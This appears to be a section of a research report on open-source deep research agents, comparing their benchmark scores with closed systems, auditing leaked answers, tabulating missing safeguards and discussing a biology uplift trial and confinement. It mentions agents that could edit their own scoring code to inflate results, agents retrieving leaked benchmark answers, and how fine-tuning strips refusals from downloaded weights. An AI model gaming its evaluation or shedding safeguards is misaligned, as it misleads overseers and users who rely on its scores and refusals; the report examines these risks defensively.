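A program can also overfit, or adapt too closely to its test. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. They took programming-contest solutions that had improved on public test cases and scored them again on private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score. Sakana AI had reported "limited overfitting"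 in its own contest experiments.

They also found that a better score often doesn't reflect a new idea. The most common edit was to adjust a number in the code, and about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. A shared record like Carnegie Mellon's might prevent some of this repetition.

If an agent can edit the code that reports its score, it can raise the score without improving anything. Ning and colleagues therefore measured every result outside the code that the agents could change. On the image task, for example, an external script timed the training. They also checked the agents' edits on that task and on NanoChat, and found no changes to the scoring code. External measurement protects the score from tampering, but an agent can still exploit a badly chosen goal.

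The largest uncertainty for AI progress is whether gains on small models carry over to the most expensive training runs. A change that helps in the first five minutes of training may do nothing, or cause harm, over several weeks. ShinkaEvolve's new penalty worked on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is about five times as large as the one used in the search but less than a tenth of the size of Tongyi DeepResearch. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is the best evidence of a benefit at full scale, but it came from doing the same calculation faster. That kind of gain is more likely to carry over to larger models than a change to how a model learns.

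Developers have to search for improvements on small models and then test a few of the best changes on larger ones, because searching at full scale isn't practical. A hundred five-minute experiments fit into one night, but a hundred month-long training runs would take more than eight years one after another. Anyone can run the small-model search with open code and one processor, but testing the results on larger models requires the computing budget of a large laboratory.

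## How close the open versions have come

One way to measure how far the open versions are behind OpenAI is to count the months until an open system matched the original deep research. Another is to compare the best open and closed systems at the same date, since OpenAI and its rivals kept improving their products. The open versions look strong by both measures on GAIA and BrowseComp, but they look weaker when every model uses the same search tools or when the test grades a whole report.

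### The months until a match

Hugging Face released its open version two days after OpenAI launched its deep research agent, but it scored 12 points lower on GAIA, even though it ran on OpenAI's o1. Tongyi DeepResearch reached OpenAI's level on GAIA about seven and a half months after the launch, but was still 8 points behind on BrowseComp.

An open model passed OpenAI's BrowseComp score of 51.5% about nine months after OpenAI launched its deep research agent. On 6 November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, a general model that can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. TestingCatalog (2025) gives its BrowseComp score as 60.2%. The gap between releases may be shorter than nine months, because another open system may have passed OpenAI's score earlier. But OpenAI must have had a working agent for some time before launching it, so its real lead was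 longer than the gap between releases.

Projects that published their training data took longer still. OpenSeeker scored 29.5% in March 2026, which The Decoder's *OpenSeeker's open-source approach aims to break up the data monopoly* describes as nearly double the previous best for a fully open agent. QUEST's largest model passed OpenAI's original score in May, 15 months after OpenAI's launch, but in only one of the two setups its developers tested. Glasseek's 9-billion-parameter model reached 61.6% in October, beating OpenAI's original on this benchmark. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a single good graphics card.

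### The distance to the newest closed systems

In September 2025, Alibaba compared its agent with OpenAI's original deep research product and o3. The results table in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* omits ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched two months earlier, so the 8-point gap on BrowseComp probably understates how far Alibaba's agent was behind the best closed system at the time.

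By April 2026 closed models were scoring far higher than the 2025 results. OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and up to 89.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a family of general models with public weights, in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 83.4%, one point below GPT-5.5 and nearly seven below GPT-5.5 Pro.

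The gap had almost vanished by the summer. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July and reported a score of 91.2% on BrowseComp (Kimi, 2026). It later published the model's weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for its new flagship and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's lead of 0.3 points over Kimi K3 amounts to about four of the benchmark's 1,266 questions and is within the margin of error for such a difference, which is about 2.2 points.

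| Date | System | What is public | GAIA (%) | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | Nothing | 67.4 | 51.5 |
| February 2025 | Hugging Face's agent with o1 | Code | 55.2 | – |
| June 2025 | OpenHands-Versa with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code | 64.2 | – |
| September 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | Weights | 70.9 | 43.4 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Weights | – | 60.2 |
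| March 2026 | OpenSeeker | Weights and data | – | 29.5 |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Nothing | – | up to 89.3 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weights | 93.1* | 83.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Nothing | – | 90.1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Weights | – | 91.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | – | 90.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | – | 91.5 |
| October 2026 | Glasseek, 9 billion parameters | Weights, data and code | 75.7* | 61.6 |

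\* On the 103 questions that need only text.

The GAIA column has gaps because the leading companies no longer rely on that benchmark. Neither OpenAI's results for Astra nor Moonshot's for Kimi K3 include it.

Scores on BrowseComp have converged partly because several models already answer about 90% of the questions, which leaves a better model little room to score higher. Moonshot writes that its Kimi K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Moonshot reports 56.0% for Kimi K3 and 63.0% for Fable 5.

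### The same benchmark under different conditions

Google's newest research agents show how hard it is to compare published scores. In spring 2026, Google released two agents for developers, both built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Research is for quick answers. Deep Research Max uses more computing time to search, reason and revise its report, and Google suggests running it overnight. Both can search a customer's private data along with the web, or the private data alone with web access switched off.

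Google published a chart comparing Max with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-5.4 isn't tuned for deep research and that Google had apparently left out GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest search model. Google's BrowseComp figure for Opus 4.6 was also lower than the 84% Anthropic reports. Anthropic had switched off the model's reasoning, which improved its score, while Google had tested it at high reasoning effort. Both figures may be correct, but which one is used can change which model appears to be ahead.

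Search tools make a larger difference. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a harder browsing benchmark, tests models both with their makers' built-in search and with a shared search service called Exa. Scores with built-in search depend on both the model and the search system, so a company with better search can score higher with an equally good model. Someone who downloads an open model doesn't get the maker's search system.

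*K-BrowseComp* (2026), which asks about Korean topics, removed this difference by giving all models the same agent program, Perplexity's search engine and ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.67% for GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 30.00% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4-mini, a much smaller OpenAI model, tied with GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by more than 15 points on this test, but by only one point on the original BrowseComp, where the two companies reported their own scores.

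GPT-5.5's advantage may come from more knowledge of Korea. The limit of ten searches may matter more, since a model that writes poor queries can often compensate by trying hundreds of them. Either way, the result suggests that the near-tie on BrowseComp depends on generous conditions, and that some open models need more searches to do the same work.

The choice of questions also affects comparisons. OpenAI and Hugging Face ran their agents on GAIA's full validation set, which includes images and other attached files. Pang and colleagues tested both Glasseek and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 103 text-only questions. DeepSeek's 93.1% is impressive, but it can't be compared directly with the score of OpenAI's original product, which was 26 points lower.

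Developers can also choose how many attempts an agent gets, how much effort it makes and how much of its record the scaffold keeps. Tongyi DeepResearch gained 15 points on BrowseComp when several copies worked on each question. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. Kimi K3 got 91.2% when the scaffold condensed the model's record after 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when the scaffold kept all of it.

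The choice of grader seems to matter least for short answers. In *HyperBrowseComp*, switching graders changed the models' overall scores by at most 0.80 percentage points, because the correct answers are short and unambiguous.

### Answers found on the web

Pang and colleagues audited five open models on BrowseComp to see how often they came across leaked answers. A program first scanned each run for searches or page requests that pointed to benchmark material, such as an address containing "browsecomp". A language model then checked whether the returned content closely matched the question. The team counted a leak only when both checks were positive. Some agents found the reference answers, and others found records of earlier agents solving the same question.

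The team then closed these routes. It blocked websites known to host benchmark data, filtered search queries and results, and restricted access to local files. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 → 46.5 | 63.4 → 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 68.6 → 65.9 |
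| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 → 75.4 | 70.2 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 → 51.9 | 71.3 → 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 → 76.2 | 64.2 → 64.1 |

The loss for Agents-A1 follows from the other figures:

0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5) ≈ 5.1 points

Correcting for leaked answers moves Agents-A1 from just above Glasseek's 61.6% to below it. Pang and colleagues stood to benefit from that result, and they give no leakage rate for their own model. Still, four of the five models lost less than three points, so leaked answers explain only a small part of the rise in open models' scores.

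Closed products don't show their full search records, so outsiders can't run the same audit on them, and their scores could be too high by an unknown amount. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* proposes testing all agents on the same isolated collection of documents.

### Answers the models already knew

Blocking websites doesn't help if a model learned the answers during training. When Pang and colleagues took away all search tools, GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions. Open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. If GPT-5.5 also gets that 28% right when it searches, its score on the remaining questions is

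(84.4 − 28) / (100 − 28) ≈ 78%

so memory accounts for some of its lead over small open agents, but not most of it.

Some open models can answer even more questions from memory. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tested 11 models without tools, and MiniMax M2.5, which has public weights, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes their next experiment, in which the models could search but the researchers had removed every document that supported the answer. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, and that of another open model, Kimi K2.6, fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The models had apparently abandoned correct guesses when a search didn't confirm them. More than half of their queries came from their own ideas rather than from search results.

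Such knowledge can be legitimate, since a model's training data will cover some of the people and events in the questions. But the data may also include the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, several scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This affects open agents directly, since most of them build on a public base model.

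The Harbin and Xiaohongshu team also wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written. The sources include earthquake catalogues and registers of software vulnerabilities. In the results Pang and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.1%, compared with 51.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The DeepSeek and OpenAI models scored far lower than they had on BrowseComp, while Gemini's score was only 8 points lower. DeepSeek's result suggests that its progress doesn't come only from memorised answers, though the closed models in this comparison were older.

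### Glasseek's claim to beat closed agents

Pang and colleagues write in their abstract that their 9-billion-parameter agent "outperforms frontier proprietary agents across almost all deep research benchmarks". Their own results don't support this. They list four closed models:

| Benchmark | Glasseek | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 61.6 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 77.3 |
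| BrowseComp-ZH | 64.0 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 82.4 |
| GAIA, text only | 75.7 | 75.0 | 71.5 | – | – |
| xbench | 50.0 | 51.3 | – | 71.6 | – |
| Seal-0 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| LiveBrowseComp | 31.3 | 28.0 | – | 51.0 | 41.5 |

Glasseek wins nine of the 19 comparisons in the table. Three of the four closed models beat it on BrowseComp, and the best of them, from ByteDance, leads by almost 16 points. Glasseek has the top score only on GAIA, where it leads GPT-5.2 by less than one question out of 103. The paper's main text describes the agent more cautiously, as "broadly comparable" to the closed models.

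Glasseek was compared with outdated closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all came out in 2025, and by October 2026 GPT-6 Astra was 30 points ahead of Glasseek on BrowseComp. The closed models' scores also come from earlier reports with their own test conditions, while Glasseek ran in its makers' scaffold with restarts. Still, it is remarkable that a very small open model does about as well as the large closed models of 2025 on some search tests.

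### Short answers and good reports

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents write reports, which none of the scores above do. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, they graded reports from four commercial products on 100 questions. A language model scored each report for qualities such as completeness and clarity, compared pairs of paragraphs to find repetition, and checked whether each cited source supported its claim. Each source scored 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.

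| | OpenAI | Perplexity | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (0 to 4) | 3.28 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 3.54 |
| Claims with full support | 71% | 56% | 55% | 69% |
| Average support score | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The average support score is the share of fully supported claims minus the share of unsupported ones. OpenAI's fully supported share was 0.71 and its score was 0.49, so about 22% of its claims were unsupported. Its reports contained an average of 109 claim-source pairs, and in about 24 of them the source didn't support the claim. OpenAI had the most claims in both categories, fully supported and unsupported. Gemini had fewer of both (9% unsupported) because its sources often supported a claim only in part.

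Qwen's lead in quality is less certain. Four of the eight authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen product, and the team adjusted the grading prompts using 120 Qwen reports. The grader's quality scores differed from human experts' scores by an average of 0.72 points, more than the gap between the best and worst products. Averaging over 100 reports removes most random error, but it would not remove a systematic preference for Qwen's style. All four products were closed services, so the study can't show how open agents compare.

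Newer benchmarks include open models. *LifeSearch* (2026) grades answers to 203 open-ended research tasks by the requirements they meet. GPT-5.6 Sol met 63.4% of the requirements by weight, Claude Opus 5 met 56.1% and GLM-5.3 met 49.2%. *RealCLI* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as an open model from August 2026, a month newer than the two closed ones. On BrowseComp, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are only 0.4 points apart, so that benchmark may also hide a gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3, another open model, might have come closer to the closed models than GLM-5.3 did.

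Other evidence also suggests that short-answer scores are a poor guide to report quality. QUEST did worse than Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp but better on two benchmarks that require longer answers with citations. In *DRBench Pro*, which measures how broadly and deeply an agent covers a professional topic, Opus 5 came first with 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which runs on the agent's original base model, came third even though it scored about 40 points below Opus 5 on BrowseComp.

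### Four months behind, or longer

General estimates put open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind.

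Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, arrived at 4.4 months in September from data on how long a task a model can complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a closed doubling, so if both rates continued, the open models would catch up in

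0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Two fitted curves are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

The BrowseComp results fit these estimates fairly well. An open model took about nine months to pass OpenAI's original score. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 90% in April 2026, and Kimi K3 reached it about three months later, in July. The lag for research agents therefore seems typical of open models, though the Korean test and *LifeSearch* suggest that the real lag in research work is longer than BrowseComp implies.

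The short lag also applies only to the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 processors. Most users will have to access it through a company that hosts it. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.

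The lag is longer for agents that a person can run at home. In October 2026, Glasseek's 9-billion-parameter model scored below two closed models from 2025 on BrowseComp, so it was at least nine months behind on that test.

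## Which safeguards the open versions lack

The table compares the safeguards of OpenAI's deep research with those of five open systems, with Glasseek representing the university projects. "Not documented" means the published descriptions don't mention a measure, though the code may contain it. The entries for DR Tulu 2 are based on Ai2's announcement, and its technical report or code may contain more. The entries for Open Deep Research and the AI Scientist apply when those systems run on a closed model.

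| Safeguard | OpenAI deep research | Open Deep Research | Tongyi DeepResearch | Glasseek | DR Tulu 2 | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | From the model it calls | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | From the model it calls |
| Blocklist | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Benchmark sites, during tests | Not documented | Not documented |
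| Output classifiers | Yes, without details | Model provider's, if any | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Model provider's, if any |
| Account monitoring | Yes | By the model provider | None on local copies | None on local copies | None on local copies | By the model provider |
| Limits on web addresses | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Stored pages only, during training | Recommended to users |
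| Code isolation | Yes | Optional, user sets it up | Separate sandbox, user sets it up | Not documented | Not documented | Recommended to users |
| Published risk evaluations | Yes | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Incidents, but no misuse tests |
| Power to withdraw access | Yes | Model provider only | None over local copies | None over local copies | None over local copies | Model provider only |

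### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The entries differ mainly because of where the model runs. When Open Deep Research uses o1, the scaffold sends the record of the search to OpenAI at every step. The model can refuse, and OpenAI can watch for abuse and close the account, much as it can in ChatGPT. The same is true of the AI Scientist when it runs on a closed model.

But an open scaffold lacks some of the original's safeguards. OpenAI built the blocklist and the limit on web addresses into the deep research product, and it created new safety data to prepare that product's model for browsing. A developer who pays to use o1 gets a model that refuses many dangerous requests but hasn't had this preparation.

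Monitoring also works less well when one scaffold serves many people. Visitors to Hugging Face's public demo presumably all used Hugging Face's account with OpenAI, so OpenAI could have cut off the whole demo but couldn't easily have picked out one abusive visitor. QUEST is a mixed case because users download its model, but by default it still sends web pages and notes to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

A downloaded model keeps only the behavior it learned in training. Tongyi Lab started from a base model, which had not gone through the later training that usually teaches chatbots to refuse requests. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes no stage that taught this. The lab collected trajectories from other open models, which may have refused some requests, but its filter kept only high-quality solutions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct answers.

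If the model answers a question correctly in six of eight attempts, earning a reward of 1 each time, and refuses in the other two, earning 0, the average reward is 0.75. Each refusal then has an advantage of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so training makes refusals less likely. That is appropriate for harmless training questions, but the technical report includes no test of whether the model also becomes less likely to refuse dangerous ones. The prompt Alibaba supplies calls for a comprehensive response to "every request" and contains no instruction to decline any.

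The report lists five limitations, none of which concerns misuse. The context window is too short for the most complex tasks, the lab has not released a larger model, and the agent's written reports need to be more faithful and closer to what users want. Reinforcement learning could be more efficient, and the agent depends on particular prompts and tools.

Researchers have found that language models refuse harmful requests less often when they work as deep research agents than when they answer directly, so a developer who builds an agent on a well-tested chat model can't assume the agent will be as cautious. A user who has the model's weights can also change its remaining refusals with further training.

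Open-weight models can also run as hosted services, where the operator has some control. Tongyi Lab offers online demos and a version on Bailian, Alibaba's commercial platform, and OpenRouter also sells access. Each operator could keep logs, add a classifier or close accounts. However, the lab recommends running the model locally for a stable experience, which makes the user the only operator.

Alibaba cannot recall copies of Tongyi DeepResearch that other people have made. One user uploaded a copy to Hugging Face with Alibaba's description, on a page titled *Tongyi DeepResearch 30B A3B* that showed 11 downloads in a month. That copy would remain if Alibaba deleted its own page. Hugging Face could remove it, but not the copies on people's own disks.

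### Protection from the user and for the user

Refusals, output classifiers and account monitoring mostly protect other people from the user. A malicious user will want to remove them and can do so on a local copy. Code isolation and limits on which web addresses the agent can reach mostly protect the user from faulty code or from instructions that strangers plant on web pages. Users normally want to keep these safeguards, so open-source developers can provide them almost as effectively as a company can.

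Open versions leave much of the security work to the user. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* warns that the only secure way to run code written by a model is to isolate it from the user's own environment. It explains how to do this with the cloud service E2B or with Docker, which runs software in containers. The documentation considers an attack through a tampered model unlikely if the model is well known and comes from a trusted provider, but doesn't rule it out. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* reference page lists a local option among several ways of running the code and calls the choice critical for security.

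Isolation is especially important for Open Deep Research because its manager agent writes every action as a program. Tongyi DeepResearch uses Python as one of five tools, and its settings include a field for the address of a separate sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Users who follow the standard setup instructions therefore get isolation. Tongyi DeepResearch's web tool is less restricted than OpenAI's because it accepts any web address, or list of addresses, the model supplies.

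Ai2 also relies on its users' judgement. It describes the first DR Tulu as intended for research and education, but released it under Apache 2.0, which doesn't limit use to those purposes. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* tell people to review its tools' output rather than accept it at face value. They also acknowledge that the general public may need more limited versions of some tools than AI researchers do. This advice can help careful users avoid mistakes, but it is not a technical barrier to careless or malicious use.

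### How much the gaps add

A missing safeguard does harm only if it lets someone do something that they couldn't have done as easily without the system. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk with the technology that people already have

Kapoor and colleagues' method for estimating the marginal risk of an open model starts with a specific threat. The analyst establishes how serious the threat already is and what defences exist, then looks for evidence of what the open model adds. Finally, the analyst considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to estimate this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks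 and biological weapons.

How much Alibaba's release of Tongyi DeepResearch added to what people could do depends on the baseline. Anyone could already run DeepSeek-V3.1, an open chat model, in the same kind of search loop. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 13 points lower than Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp, which is a rough measure of what the release added beyond existing open models. The release added much more compared with a search engine alone. Tongyi DeepResearch's lack of documented refusal training matters more if the agent can find things for a malicious user that other open models can't.

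The risk also depends on what other obstacles a person would face in causing harm. OpenAI judged that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, although it used no classified information and said this limited its assessment. It noted that fissile material and enrichment facilities are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. An open agent that answers questions about nuclear physics doesn't remove those obstacles.

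Compiling a profile of a private person, unlike developing a weapon, takes no special materials and little skill. It does take hours of patient searching, which a research agent does for its user. A search engine offers many of the same pages, but an agent makes it practical to search through them for a hundred strangers. In OpenAI's own tests, its added protections prevented most violations of its privacy policy. Missing safeguards may therefore harm privacy more often than they contribute to weapons development, though a single weapon could do far more damage.

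Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a growing risk. If ten successive releases each raised a malicious user's chance of success by 10%, each increase would look minor, but together they would multiply the chance by 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before February 2025.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

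In a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer than an ordinary chatbot test to measuring what people could do with fewer safeguards.

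The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Each worked alone on five tasks that model the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

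The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759), and among all participants, the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any individual task.

The models may still have helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of the steps were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the other group.

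After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's rate, this gives

6.6% × 1.32 ≈ 8.7%

or about two more successes per 100 novices. The range runs from two fewer to nine more.

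### Reassurance and its limits

The trial supports the view that practical skill is a larger obstacle than information. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such errors. Participants who used the models more in cell culture did not do better. Good scores on written biology questions evidently don't translate directly into success in the lab, which weakens the case that an open agent without refusals would give a novice a dangerous new ability.

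Others can reasonably answer that the trial was too small to settle the question. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the real rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its null result doesn't show that the effect is zero. The pooled estimate is more informative, but the team chose that analysis after the planned one proved too weak.

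The models were also from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available only in August, during the trial. Open models have since far surpassed the search scores of that period. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the weaknesses they observed. They caution against using their results to estimate the worst case or the effect of adding further tools to a model.

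Deep research agents are one such added tool, but the trial did not measure their effect separately. SecureBio's small test of ChatGPT agent suggests that thorough literature searching can help with some hard biology questions. The trial also tested novices, while OpenAI based its "medium" rating for deep research on how it could help experts, who are better able to spot errors and use correct answers.

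The trial's tasks were easier in some ways than a real attacker's work, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This is a fairly minor concern, because Hong and colleagues registered the main measure before the work began and say that funders had no authority over the design.

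The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices a very large benefit. It provides much weaker evidence about experts or about an open research agent in late 2026, and none about privacy violations, where the obstacle is time rather than laboratory skill.

### What open developers could add

Developers could start by testing their agents for misuse and publishing the results. OpenAI used 255 requests to test privacy. At the per-question costs given earlier for Hugging Face's scaffold, a test of that size would cost roughly $84 to $2,600, depending on the model. StrongREJECT, one of the tests OpenAI used to measure resistance to jailbreaks, is an academic benchmark that others can use. A university team that can afford hundreds of processor-hours of training can probably afford these tests too, and the published results would show users how an agent responds to misuse before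 they install it.

They could also include refusals in the training data. Du and colleagues trained OpenSeeker on 11,700 samples, so adding 500 examples of dangerous requests with suitable refusals would be only about 4% of the total. In reinforcement learning, a team could reward the agent for declining a dangerous request and for answering a harmless one on a similar subject. Without the second reward, the agent might learn to refuse everything that mentions a virus. OpenAI tested for this mistake with requests such as translating an alarming question into Spanish.

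Refusal training would mainly affect people who use the agent as released. That may still prevent some harm, since many users never retrain a model. But Ai2 needed as few as 100 questions to improve an agent on a new research task, and a determined user might not need much more data to undo the refusal training.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is harder to reverse, because a user can't recover knowledge the model never learned just by changing how it behaves. OpenAI lists this among its measures against biological and other weapons. It offers less protection in a research agent than in an ordinary chatbot, since the agent can look up what the model never learned. It should help most with knowledge that is hard to find online. Open-source developers who build on an existing model depend on that model's maker to have removed the material.

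Safeguards that protect the user are easier to keep in place because an honest user would have little reason to switch them off, though anyone still could. Hugging Face could run code in isolation by default and require a deliberate change to run it directly on the user's computer. Alibaba could restrict its web tool to addresses that the search engine has returned, with an option to approve others. DR Tulu already applies a similar rule to its citations.

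## Can research agents be kept confined?

The quick appearance of open versions suggests an argument against confinement, with three premises:

1. Outsiders can work out the design of a research agent from public facts.
2. The models and data they need are available.
3. No supplier can block the work.

If all three are true, a developer who keeps an agent secret gains only time, because somebody else will eventually build an equivalent and may publish it, even if nobody leaks or steals the original.

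### What outsiders could infer

The first premise holds well for deep research agents. OpenAI outlined how it trained its agent in the launch announcement. Hugging Face wrote its scaffold in a day, and Alibaba's lab published its own training sequence within four months.

The launch also showed competitors that the product was worth building, which can matter more than technical detail. Ben Cottier studied an earlier case, the spread of models like OpenAI's GPT-3, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors to build such a model in 2020, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would improve. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer to discover this, with a range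 of one to 18 months.

A company can't easily hide that kind of information about a product it wants to sell. OpenAI advertised deep research, and Google described AlphaEvolve publicly six days before OpenEvolve appeared, so neither case is much evidence about an agent that a laboratory uses internally and never announces.

### A supply of models that depends on a few companies

The second premise is true now, but only because several companies choose to publish their models' weights. OpenSeeker, QUEST, Glasseek and DR Tulu all started from Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, builders could keep using the old ones or switch to models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they might miss gains like the one QUEST got from a newer base model.

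The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. Suppose each developer of a sufficiently strong model has a 20% chance of publishing its weights in a given year, whatever the others do. With one developer, there is an 80% chance that the weights stay private. With ten, the chance is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same general point, that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It adds that such controls also get in the way of beneficial uses.

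Training data is easier to replace, as the university teams showed.

### Suppliers and processors

The third premise was false for Hugging Face's first open copy, because OpenAI could have cut off its access to o1. Later builders removed much of this dependence by training on the outputs of open models and running their searches locally.

Processor suppliers have little control over agent training either, because the training needs so few processors. Glasseek's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 1,776 processor-hours, or less than two and a half days on 32 processors. A government could hardly restrict jobs of that size without also restricting much ordinary computing.

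The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose controls were at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even then, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Agent training has no comparable bottleneck, though training a large base model comes closer because it needs many advanced chips in one place.

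The third premise is therefore much stronger for the agent than for the model underneath it. Together, the premises support the limited conclusion that a competent team can rebuild an advertised research agent up to the level that public base models allow.

### The slower spread of GPT-3

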